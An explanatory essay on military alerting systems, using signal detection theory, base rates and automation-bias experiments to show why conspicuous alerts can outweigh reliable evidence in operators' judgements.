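# Military alerting systems and the risk that conspicuous signals outweigh reliable ones

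## Alerts, false alarms and base rates

An alerting system is automation that monitors sensor data and signals a person when something in it may need attention. Warships, air-defence batteries, missile-warning centres and industrial control rooms use such systems because their sensors produce far more readings than a crew could examine one by one. The signal is called an alert or, usually in industrial plants, an alarm. It may be a tone, a flashing symbol, a line of red text or a synthetic voice.

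A warship's radar detects an aircraft forty miles out, flying towards the ship. Its speed and heading match a rule stored in the combat system, so its symbol turns red and flashes, and a buzzer sounds. The colour, flashing and sound give the alert high salience, meaning that it draws attention strongly compared with what surrounds it. How far the crew should change their minds about whether the aircraft is attacking depends on the alert's reliability, meaning how well it distinguishes real attackers from everything else that flies towards ships. Doubling the buzzer's volume would make the alert more salient but no more reliable, because the rule that triggers it would stay the same.

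### From sensor reading to action

Several steps precede a decision to fire at an aircraft. The radar returns a noisy reading. Software computes a score from that reading, perhaps together with others, and issues an alert if the score is above a threshold. The alert draws the operator's attention to the contact. The operator then forms a diagnosis, a judgement of what the contact is and what it means, such as "hostile fighter" or "airliner off its route". Finally, somebody acts on the diagnosis by calling the aircraft on the radio, firing, or leaving it alone.

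An alert threshold discards information about the strength of the evidence. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, described a threshold as converting evidence of degree into a positive or negative decision. A score barely over the threshold and a score far beyond it produce the same red symbol, and an operator who sees only the symbol cannot recover the score. The decision to act can also be yes-or-no. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, give the example of a fault-management system in a nuclear plant that assigns a value of 0.9 to the presence of a fault. Somebody still has to either shut the plant down or keep it running. A crew therefore faces two yes-or-no decisions, one about what to look at and one about what to do, and there is no reason why the same threshold should suit both.

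Engineers call the operator's job in such a system supervisory control. The operator oversees automation that does the routine sensing and controlling, and steps in when something seems wrong. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, counted military command among the fields moving toward supervisory control, and cited a 1979 Army figure of 70 automated or computer-aided systems at the concept stage. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, described the work as changing from the hand-and-eye skills of manual control to monitoring, planning and managing faults. Supervisors look at raw data only part of the time, often only after an alert, so the alert threshold determines much of what they examine.

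### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard account of how detectors succeed and fail. According to Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, engineers developed it in the early 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon extended it to human observers. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the classic example of a Second World War radar operator who watches a line sweep round a circular screen and decides whether a brief glow is an aircraft.

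In the model, every contact gets a score on a single scale. The scores of harmless contacts and threats form two overlapping bell curves, with threats scoring higher on average. Wherever the designer puts the threshold, some threats will fall below it and some harmless contacts above it. The four possible outcomes are therefore a detected threat, a missed threat, a false alarm and a harmless contact correctly ignored.

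| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No threat** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off the alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that do. These two rates are enough to describe the detector, since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that one harmless contact in a hundred triggers an alert. People often confuse this with the share of alerts that are false, which can be very different.

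The theory separates how good the detector is from where its threshold sits. The measure of quality is the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The sensitivity of a detector, d′, is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, and 0.99 gives about 2.33. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two bell curves. If it is zero, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. In Zhou's (2026) laboratory study of baggage checks, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time had a d′ of 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56. A detector with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 has a d′ of about 4.65, which is very good.

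Moving the threshold changes the hit and false-alarm rates but leaves d′ the same. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments in which student pilots used a traffic display that warned of aircraft on a conflicting path. With a neutral threshold, the warning sounded for 36 of 46 conflicts and 10 of 34 harmless passes. With a lower threshold, in the second experiment, it sounded for 42 of the 46 conflicts and 16 of the 34 harmless passes, giving six more hits and six more false alarms. The d′ was 1.33 in the first experiment and works out at about 1.4 in the second, so the display was practically as good at telling conflicts from harmless passes in both.

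Signal detection theory assumes a clear line between threats and non-threats, but that line often doesn't exist. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock give an example from air traffic control, using a rule that defines a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller handling many climbing and descending aircraft may treat a pair 8 miles apart as urgent, but may hardly react to a pair 6 miles apart in level cruise. They propose treating an event as a signal to some degree between 0 and 1. In their example, a separation of 5 miles counts as 0.9 of a conflict and 10 miles as 0.5. Military contacts present the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, since an armed aircraft whose pilot is only testing a ship's reactions is neither plainly a threat nor plainly harmless. The hit rate quoted for a threat detector therefore depends on how such cases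 are classified.

### Why designers set the threshold low

A missed missile can sink the ship, while a false alarm seems only to make someone look at a screen. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically set the alert threshold low because they assume that misses are worse. The need for time to respond also favours a low threshold. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones analysed collision warnings for cars and explained that an earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more often unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard has gone away by itself.

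Let *p* be the base rate, the share of contacts the detector examines that are real threats. Let C(miss) and C(FA) be the losses from a miss and a false alarm. If a contact has probability *q* of being a threat, silence has an expected loss of *q* × C(miss) and an alert has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × C(FA). An alert is worth issuing when silence has the higher expected loss, which happens when the odds of a threat, *q* / (1 − *q*), exceed the threshold C(FA) / C(miss).

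Those odds come from two places. One is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio of the score: how many times more probable that score is when the contact is a threat than when it is harmless. Multiplying the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the score. Rearranged, this gives the best threshold, which textbooks write as β:

β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [C(FA) / C(miss)]

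The system should issue an alert whenever the likelihood ratio of the score exceeds β. A fuller version of the formula for β also counts the benefits of correct decisions, adding the benefit of a correct rejection to the cost of a false alarm and the benefit of a hit to the cost of a miss. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* applies this version to someone who looks out of the window and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. Medicine has the same problem under another name. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* formulates it using the prevalence of a disease and the test results of sick and healthy people.

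The two brackets move the threshold in opposite directions, since serious misses lower it and rare threats raise it. If one contact in a thousand is a threat and both errors are equally bad, β is 999, and an alert makes sense only when the evidence is overwhelming. For β to fall to 1, a miss has to be 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Designers seem to pay much more attention to how bad each error is than to the base rate. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley blamed many false alarms on designers who leave the base rate out of the trade-off.

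The harm from a false alarm also usually gets too little attention. It is small if the alert only leads to a glance. If the alert leads more or less directly to a missile launch, a false alarm can kill an airliner full of people. The same formula then gives a far higher threshold, and a low setting that makes sense for directing attention can be indefensible.

### How often an alert is true

What the operator needs to know, with the red symbol flashing, is how probable a threat is given the alert. This is the alert's predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Bayes' rule supplies it. Among all contacts, the share that are threats and trigger an alert is *p* × H. The share that are harmless and trigger an alert is (1 − *p*) × FA. So:

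Predictive value = *p*H / [*p*H + (1 − *p*)FA]

If one contact in 1,000 is a threat, then 100,000 contacts include 100 threats and 99,900 harmless contacts. The excellent detector described above, with its hit rate of 0.99 and false-alarm rate of 0.01, catches 99 of the threats but also gives an alert for 999 of the harmless contacts. The crew gets 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9%, are true.

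Most people guess 90% or more. The detector is working as it should, and the alert is fairly informative, since it raises the probability of a threat from 0.1% to 9%, a factor of about ninety. The alert's likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of roughly 1 to 10. The probability is still low because there are so many harmless contacts that the 1% of them that trigger false alarms far outnumber the threats detected.

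The threshold is not necessarily wrong either. If the two bell curves have the same width, this detector's threshold is at β = 1, the best setting for someone who thinks a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the same detector's best setting for other judgments of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, with threats still at one in 1,000.

| A miss costs as much as | Best β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
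|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 999 | 80% | 0.007% | 92% |
| 100 false alarms | 10 | 97% | 0.24% | 29% |
| 999 false alarms | 1 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.1 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 3% |

A designer who worries about missing real threats and calculates correctly will therefore build a system whose alerts are mostly false. That can be the right design, but it would be a mistake to treat a single alert as an established fact.

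In an early analysis of car alarms, *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) examined devices that warn a driver of an impending crash. They assumed cheap and reliable radars, sensors with little noise, and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. Even so, they argued, the probability of a collision given an alarm can be quite low, because collisions are so rare among the situations the device examines. This part of their argument follows from Bayes' rule, so it doesn't depend on how drivers behave, and it holds for any detector that watches for rare events. In air defence, the base rate depends largely on how many friendly and civilian aircraft are flying for each hostile one.

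Where someone has counted false alarms in field systems, the results match the arithmetic. Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic systems in which well over half of the conflict alerts may be false. Laboratory studies tend to use base rates high enough to make alerts look good. Zhou put a forbidden item in 30% of the X-ray images, so an aid that was right 90% of the time gave 34 "Danger" messages per hundred bags, of which 27 were correct, a predictive value of 79%. If only one bag in 1,000 held a forbidden item, the same aid would still be 90% accurate, but its predictive value would be just under 1%.

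Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this dependence to create alarms with predictive values from 0.1 to 0.9, changing only how often the critical event occurred. They also point out that a person who works with an alarm for months may form a fair impression of how often it turns out to be true, but has no comparable way to learn its hit rate and false-alarm rate. An operator who moves to a place with a different base rate therefore carries over an impression that no longer fits, even if the equipment is identical.

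Silence also has a predictive value, which is the share of silent cases in which there is no threat. It rises when threats are rarer. In the example above, the detector stays silent on 98,902 contacts and is wrong about one of them. The same device therefore gives the crew alerts that are usually false and silence that is almost always correct. One way crews adapt is by starting to ignore the alarm.

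### When a second alert adds something

The natural response to an alert with a 9% chance of being real is to look for confirmation. If a second detector of the same quality, using a different sensor, also signals a threat, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the likelihood ratios multiply. The odds of a threat, initially 1 to 999, become 99 × 99 to 999, or nearly 10 to 1, and the probability rises to about 91%. Counting gives the same answer, because the second detector confirms about 98 of the 99 true alerts and only about 10 of the 999 false ones.

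Now suppose that the second alert comes from the same radar return as the first. A civil aircraft has produced a misleading echo, and two programs reading that echo have both flagged it. The second alert would have appeared whether or not the aircraft was a threat, so its likelihood ratio, given the first alert, is 1, and the probability stays at 9%. But the two situations can look identical to people in the room, with two consoles flashing and two people reporting the same contact.

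Most real cases fall between the two. The next table assumes that a shared cause makes the second detector repeat a certain share of the first detector's false alarms, and that its other errors are independent.

| False alarms that both share | Probability of a threat after two alerts |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

The probability that agreeing alerts are correct drops steeply at the top of the table, from near certainty to less than 50% when only a tenth of the false alarms share a cause. The number of alerts that agree therefore means little until someone knows where each got its data. Two good detectors with a common flaw are much less reliable together than their separate test results suggest, and separate tests would never reveal the problem.

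### The detector and its human monitor

The operator is also a detector. He judges the contact from its height and course, with his own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled machine and operator as a single detection system in which the two watch partly correlated noisy channels. The correlation matters because an operator who checks an alert against the data that triggered it repeats some of the alert's errors.

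Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the machine the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods's main finding was that this setting does not give the best performance for the machine and the person together. Their combined performance was highly sensitive to how the threshold interacted with the person's monitoring strategy, and a badly matched pair could achieve only a narrow range of hit and error rates. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. Wickens and Colcombe conclude from the same analysis that the pair outperforms the person alone only if the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

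A simple calculation shows how workload alone can produce such an effect. Suppose the crew can properly examine 500 alerts in the time that 100,000 contacts take to pass, and nobody examines the rest. With the threshold at β = 1, the detector issues 1,098 alerts. The crew gets to fewer than half of them, and if it picks them at random, it examines about 45 of the 100 threats. At β = 10, the detector issues about 336 alerts and the crew examines them all, including about 97 threats. The detector misses more threats at the second setting, but the crew examines more than twice as many. This calculation is much cruder than Sorkin and Woods's model, and a real crew would not choose at random. But the original calculation counted a false alarm as one wasted glance and ignored the limit on how many alerts the crew can examine.

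In principle, operators should respond to an alert by requiring less evidence of their own before concluding that a threat is present. If the odds of a threat are 1 to 10 after the alert, their own observations need a likelihood ratio of only about 10 to make a threat as likely as not, compared with 999 without any alert system. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarises earlier research which found that people do shift their criterion in the direction of the aid's signal, but by less than would be optimal. In simple detection tasks of this sort, the usual error has been to give the aid too little weight rather than too much.

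Zhou's baggage study directly measured how well a screener and an aid performed together. With a simple two-message alarm, their combined d′ was about 70% higher than the aid's alone when the aid was right 70% of the time, 41% higher when it was right 80% of the time, and 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. The person therefore added less as the aid improved, which fits the idea of two overlapping detectors. These figures need caution because Zhou tested six people at each level of reliability, had no condition in which they worked without an aid, and excluded one participant whose accuracy was lower than the machine's. The exclusion is understandable, since he may have misunderstood the task, but Sorkin and Woods would want a pair that does worse than its own machine to be counted.

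### Where volume, colour and wording come in

A detector's sensitivity, d′, depends on its hit rate and false-alarm rate. The best threshold depends on the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is. Predictive value depends on the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate. None of the three depends on how loud an alert is, what colour it is or whether it uses the word "hostile".

Salience does affect whether anyone notices. Let *s* be the share of alerts that the crew notices, and suppose that a true alert and a false one look and sound the same, as they must if one rule triggers both. Then the crew notices *s* × H of the threats and *s* × FA of the harmless contacts. The probability that a noticed alert is true is:

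*p*H*s* / [*p*H*s* + (1 − *p*)FA*s*]

The *s* cancels out. If a louder buzzer raises *s* from one half to one, the crew notices twice as many real threats and twice as many false alarms, so each alert is still 9% likely to be true. Noticing more real threats can be a good reason to fit a louder buzzer, but the crew has no more reason to believe an alert because it is louder.

The cockpit experiments of Wickens and Colcombe varied the form of the conflict warning but kept the designed rates of hits and false alarms the same. In half of the conditions, the warning turned the border of the traffic display red; in the other half, a synthetic voice said "conflict conflict".

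An alert's colour can carry evidence if the designer ties it to the score. If a system shows red for high scores and amber for middling ones, each colour has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and operators have more reason to believe a red alert than an amber one. If the system showed every alert in red, the screen would be more striking, but the colour would no longer separate stronger evidence from weaker.

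Alerts can also mislead when their labels go beyond what the detector has measured. If the ship's system labels each of its 1,098 alerts "hostile", the label is wrong 999 times, whereas "closing fast" may be right every time if the radar has measured the speed correctly.

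## Why conspicuous signals get too much weight

Making a buzzer louder does not change its likelihood ratio, so loudness should not affect the crew's estimate of the threat. It may still do so in three ways. A loud alert draws attention first, and other data may go unread. People may give striking evidence too much weight when they combine it with other evidence. Once someone has identified the contact, later data can seem to fit that identification. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others, and much of the error that looks like excessive trust in an alert seems to come from not checking other data.

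### What the crew looks at first

In the early 1990s the psychologist Judy Edworthy and colleagues played warning sounds to listeners and asked how urgent each one seemed. Sounds seemed more urgent when they were faster, higher-pitched or repeated more times. Perceived urgency depends on the sound alone, so a designer can give an urgent sound to a reliable detector or an unreliable one. It is sensible to reserve the most urgent sounds for the most dangerous events, but the crew then learns from the sound how bad the event would be, not how likely it is.

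Attention can distort a judgement even if the operator correctly weighs everything he reads. Suppose an alert has raised the odds of an attack from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 10, as in the earlier example. The consoles also show that the aircraft is climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Suppose the code is 20 times as common among harmless aircraft as among attackers, climbing is five times as common, and the two are independent. An operator who reads everything reaches odds of 1 to 1,000. One who has only half a minute and uses it to look at the flashing symbol stays at 1 to 10, which is a hundred times too high.

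Size and position on the screen matter when time is short. An operator will probably read a large symbol in the middle of the display, but may never reach an altitude figure on a secondary page.

### The strength and the weight of evidence

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012; first published in 1992) is the best-known account of how people misjudge evidence they have read. Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much it deserves to be trusted. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. They argued that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight, which would make people overconfident when evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when it is unremarkable but reliable.

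An early draft of the paper appears with Tversky (1990) in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force's research office. The draft describes the main experiment, in which sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw samples of spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The most accurate student won $20.

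Each head multiplies the odds of a bias towards heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. So only the surplus of heads over tails matters. A surplus of five gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%, whether the coin was spun five times or 33.

| Spins | Heads | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 7 | 88% | 77% |
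| 17 | 11 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 33 | 19 | 88% | 60% |

The four samples are equally good evidence, but the students were far more impressed by five heads in a row than by 19 out of 33. Their answer for five straight heads was only 4.5 points too high, while their answer for 33 spins was 28 points too low. On a warship, a few seconds of radar data showing a steep dive resemble the five heads, and several minutes of data showing a gentle climb resemble the 33 spins. If crews behave like the students, the bigger danger is that they will give the gentle climb too little weight.

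Strength in this sense differs from salience. Five heads in five tosses is extreme because of the result itself, whereas a designer can make any symbol red. Tversky and Griffin noted that other psychologists had traced similar effects to vividness and salience, but did not try to explain their own results. Applying the coin results to buzzers and flashing symbols is therefore an argument by analogy.

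Another experiment in Tversky's report is closer to the problem of rare threats. Forty students received both a base rate and a sample of ten spins. When a bias towards heads had a base rate of 10%, seven heads should have raised the probability to 36%, but the median answer was 60%. Five heads and five tails should have left the probability at the base rate, but the median answer was 22.5% when the base rate was 10%, and 60% when it was 90%. The students used the base rate, but the sample influenced their answers more than twice as much, although the two should have counted equally.

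Paying people for accuracy reduces the bias. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the coin experiment with real dice and 111 people at Durham University. The experimenters secretly chose one of two cups of dice, rolled the dice and announced the colours. Participants then bet on which cup it was, at a range of odds, and earned £24 on average. They were still more confident after the more extreme of two equally informative samples, but the average gap was 6.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 in the original.

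Part of that reduction comes from an adjustment for risk aversion. A cautious gambler's bets don't directly reveal his beliefs, so Antoniou and colleagues measured each person's attitude to risk separately. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 12.3 points, and bets made after seeing five dice out of five implied a belief of 93%, slightly above the correct 88%. With it, the same bets implied a belief of only 70%. Participants in quantitative subjects responded less to strength, but it still affected them. The experiment supports the claim that extreme evidence gets too much weight relative to dull evidence of equal value, but whether people overreact to it in absolute terms depends on the adjustment.

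Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, asked a different question, using "strength" to mean how informative a signal is. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. This can't explain the differences between the four coin samples, which are equally informative, but it does apply to alerts. People would probably overreact to the cockpit warning that Wickens and Colcombe set to a low threshold, which had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. They would probably underreact to the warship's alert, which has a likelihood ratio of 99. Underreacting to the alert won't protect a crew that also forgets the base rate. An operator who treats the ratio as 10 instead of 99, but starts from even odds, will think an attack is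 91% likely when the correct figure is 9%.

### After somebody names the contact

Once someone on the ship calls the contact "hostile" or "airliner", the crew is likely to ask only how well each new report fits that label, when it should also ask how well the report fits the alternatives.

Tversky's report includes an experiment on this mistake. Fifty students estimated the probability that a coin with seven heads in 12 spins was one that comes up heads 60% of the time. In one version, the alternative was a fair coin. Seven heads hardly distinguish those two coins, and the correct answer was 54%. In the other version, the alternative was a coin that comes up heads only 25% of the time. Seven heads are strong evidence against that coin, and the correct answer was 95%. The median answers were 55% and 65%. The students mostly judged how well seven heads fitted the 60% coin, and the alternative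 made little difference. Similarly, "flying straight at us" fits a hostile aircraft very well, but it is poor evidence for telling one from an airliner whose route passes over the ship, because it fits both.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, investigated whether people become overconfident by picking out evidence for an answer they have already chosen and disregarding evidence against it. If a crew does this with a label, small errors add up. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 10 after the alert, and ten uninformative reports follow. Each has a true likelihood ratio of 1, but the crew reads each one as slightly hostile, with a ratio of 1.3. After the tenth report, the crew thinks an attack is 58% likely, although it has learned nothing since the alert.

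Expectation can also change what people recall. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. They gave these accounts after deciding and may have filled in the cues in hindsight, so this is weaker evidence about what they perceived at the time. Investigators used the term scenario fulfilment for a similar process aboard USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

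### The automation-bias experiments

Automation bias is the habit of acting on a machine's output or silence without giving other evidence enough weight. It leads to two kinds of error, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give the standard definitions in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the automation's incorrect direction.

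The experiment people usually cite for both is by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong directive for another six. The experimenters told participants that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

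| Average per participant | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong directives, even though an on-screen reading that they knew to be reliable contradicted each one. Only one person followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23% followed all of them. The 3% figure slightly understates how much the unaided group missed, because any button press counted as noticing one of these events, even the wrong button. The same rule applied to the aided group, so it does not explain the large difference between them.

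Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarised their result by saying that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided group got five more right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. The totals hardly justify that alarm, but they do support the narrower criticism that the aided participants' own monitoring added little. Someone who obeyed the aid every time and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, and the aided participants averaged less than one more than that.

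A second experiment in Skitka's report tested obvious remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some were told to verify every directive, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure had a detectable effect on errors, nor did adding a second crew member. Explaining automation bias to participants reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the crew study. A companion simulation at NASA found both kinds of error in two-pilot crews, though it had no single-pilot crews for comparison.

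In the airline-pilot study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this association afterwards, and it may exist because careful pilots tend both to check their instruments and to feel accountable.

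### Salience, deference and expectation

A student may follow a wrong directive because the message caught his attention and he never looked at the gauge (salience). He may have seen the gauge but trusted the computer more (deference to machines). Or he may have been expecting a gauge to go red and accepted a message that fit (confirmation of expectations). These explanations predict much the same errors but call for different remedies. Training people to distrust a computer, for example, won't do much for those who never look at the gauge. Alberdi (2009) made a similar point about the word "over-reliance", which covers several mechanisms and encourages organisations to respond with training that can't fix all of them.

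Skitka tried to separate salience from deference with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a loud bang while flying an aircraft. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and had to choose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, and most students chose the more reliable source. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

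Deference to the computer should have moved these averages towards it. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had probably followed wrong directives because they had not checked the gauges, and the scenario results also suggest this. However, the scenarios were very different from a cockpit, because nobody was under time pressure and the "flashing" message was only described on paper. The average for the aircraft scenario also combines one cluster of students who leaned towards the computer with another who leaned towards the gauges.

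The salience of an alert also cannot explain errors of omission, because an aid that fails to announce an event shows nothing conspicuous. The missed events suggest that participants had left the monitoring to the aid. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (correlation 0.66). Leaving the monitoring to the aid is closer to deference, but it is a decision about where to look and doesn't require believing that the computer is more reliable than the gauges.

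Deference can also do harm when a signal is inconspicuous. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The software's figures were ordinary account entries, yet its users accepted them despite substantial contrary evidence, preferring to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

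A better experiment would hold the aid's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate constant, and vary one other factor at a time. The table shows how each change would affect the number of wrong directives people follow if a single explanation accounted for all of them.

| Change | If salience is responsible | If deference is responsible | If expectation is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the message in small grey text | Fewer errors | No change | No change |
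| Show the contrary gauge reading just as prominently | Fewer errors | No change | No change |
| Attribute the message to a human lookout | No change | Fewer errors | No change |
| Have the message contradict the story participants heard beforehand | No change | No change | Fewer errors |

The researchers should also track participants' eyes, because looking at the gauge and overruling it is a different mistake from never looking. The story would have to create an expectation without containing any real evidence, and participants would need to know the base rate. A truthful briefing that an attack is likely changes the base rate, so participants would be right to take it into account. The causes probably combine, so the useful result would be how much each change reduces the errors.

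### When people ignore alerts, and when they are right to act on them

People also trust machines too little. In the simple detection tasks of the previous section, participants shifted towards an aid's signal by less than they should have. Even the students who followed most of the wrong directives underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. Someone can underrate a machine and still obey it if checking means looking away from a joystick task and obeying means pressing a button. The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if the flight simulator errors came mostly from failing to check.

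Conspicuous warnings can also fail completely. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. They also discuss the Navy's Aegis combat system as a case of bias against automation.

It is unclear how much these findings explain real disasters. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, questioned whether biases found in college students doing artificial tasks account for much of the human contribution to a disaster, particularly when the researchers have not examined the disaster in detail. Nearly all the numbers in this section come from students. The experiments with pilots suggest that professional experience doesn't remove the errors, but they are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make them.

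Acting on the alarming signal can also be the right choice. In Skitka's nuclear scenario, the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Students sided with whichever source indicated a need for a shutdown in just over two-thirds of their choices. Skitka called this an action bias, and it was stronger when a missed failure could release radioactivity.

Suppose the source calling for a shutdown is right 80% of the time, the other is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand. The probability of overheating is then 31%. Shutting down is still the better choice if a missed failure is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, which it surely is if radioactivity could escape. But if overheating had a base rate of one in 1,000, a missed failure would have to be about 2,250 times as bad to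 justify a shutdown. The scenario included no base rate, so we can't tell whether the students were biased or sensibly cautious.

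## How false alarms change the way operators respond

In the warship example, 9% of the alerts are true, so there is a 39% chance that ten alerts in a row are all false. An operator who has just investigated ten harmless aircraft will probably take longer to investigate the eleventh, or ignore it, even though it may be the attacker. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Frequent false alarms make people respond to alerts slowly, selectively or not at all, even when the alerts are true.

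### Compliance and reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alerting system: compliance, which is acting when the alert sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it does not. A false alarm gives the operator a reason to doubt the next alert but not to doubt silence, so it should mainly reduce compliance. A miss happens while the system is silent, so it should mainly reduce reliance.

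On this account, a low threshold makes operators slower to answer alerts but more willing to do other work between them. Wickens and Colcombe found roughly this pattern with their cockpit display. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching for traffic conflicts. With the lower threshold, which gave four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less with the warnings but tracked the target better. They also judged conflicts more accurately, possibly because a pilot who waits a few seconds sees more of the other aircraft's path. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the extra false alarms were worth accepting because misses were harmful.

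However, Manzey and colleagues cite work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. A likely reason is that people form one general opinion of a machine. Operators who decide that a detector is erratic may start watching the raw radar picture even when the detector is silent, and the low threshold then no longer frees their attention for other tasks. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, conclude that misses also damage both. They describe experiments with up to eight automated aids, in which errors by one aid quickly reduced people's trust in the others, even though they were still working perfectly.

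Researchers disagree about what the older results show. Manzey and colleagues list a 2006 paper by Dixon and Wickens as evidence that compliance and reliance are separate, while Ruskin and colleagues list it as evidence that they are not. It seems safe to say that false alarms damage compliance, and that designers shouldn't assume reliance will be unaffected.

### How fast people respond

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) reports the standard experiment on response times. Participants worked on a tracking task while also responding to warnings whose predictive value varied. Bonuses and penalties rewarded accurate tracking and quick responses, so every response to a false warning took attention from tracking that could earn a bonus.

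When most warnings were true, people responded quickly. When a middling to low share were true, response times split into a fast cluster and a slow one. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were still fast when 39% of warnings were true, and the clear shift to slow responses came at 25%, the lowest share in the experiment. The warship's alerts were true only 9% of the time, well below that.

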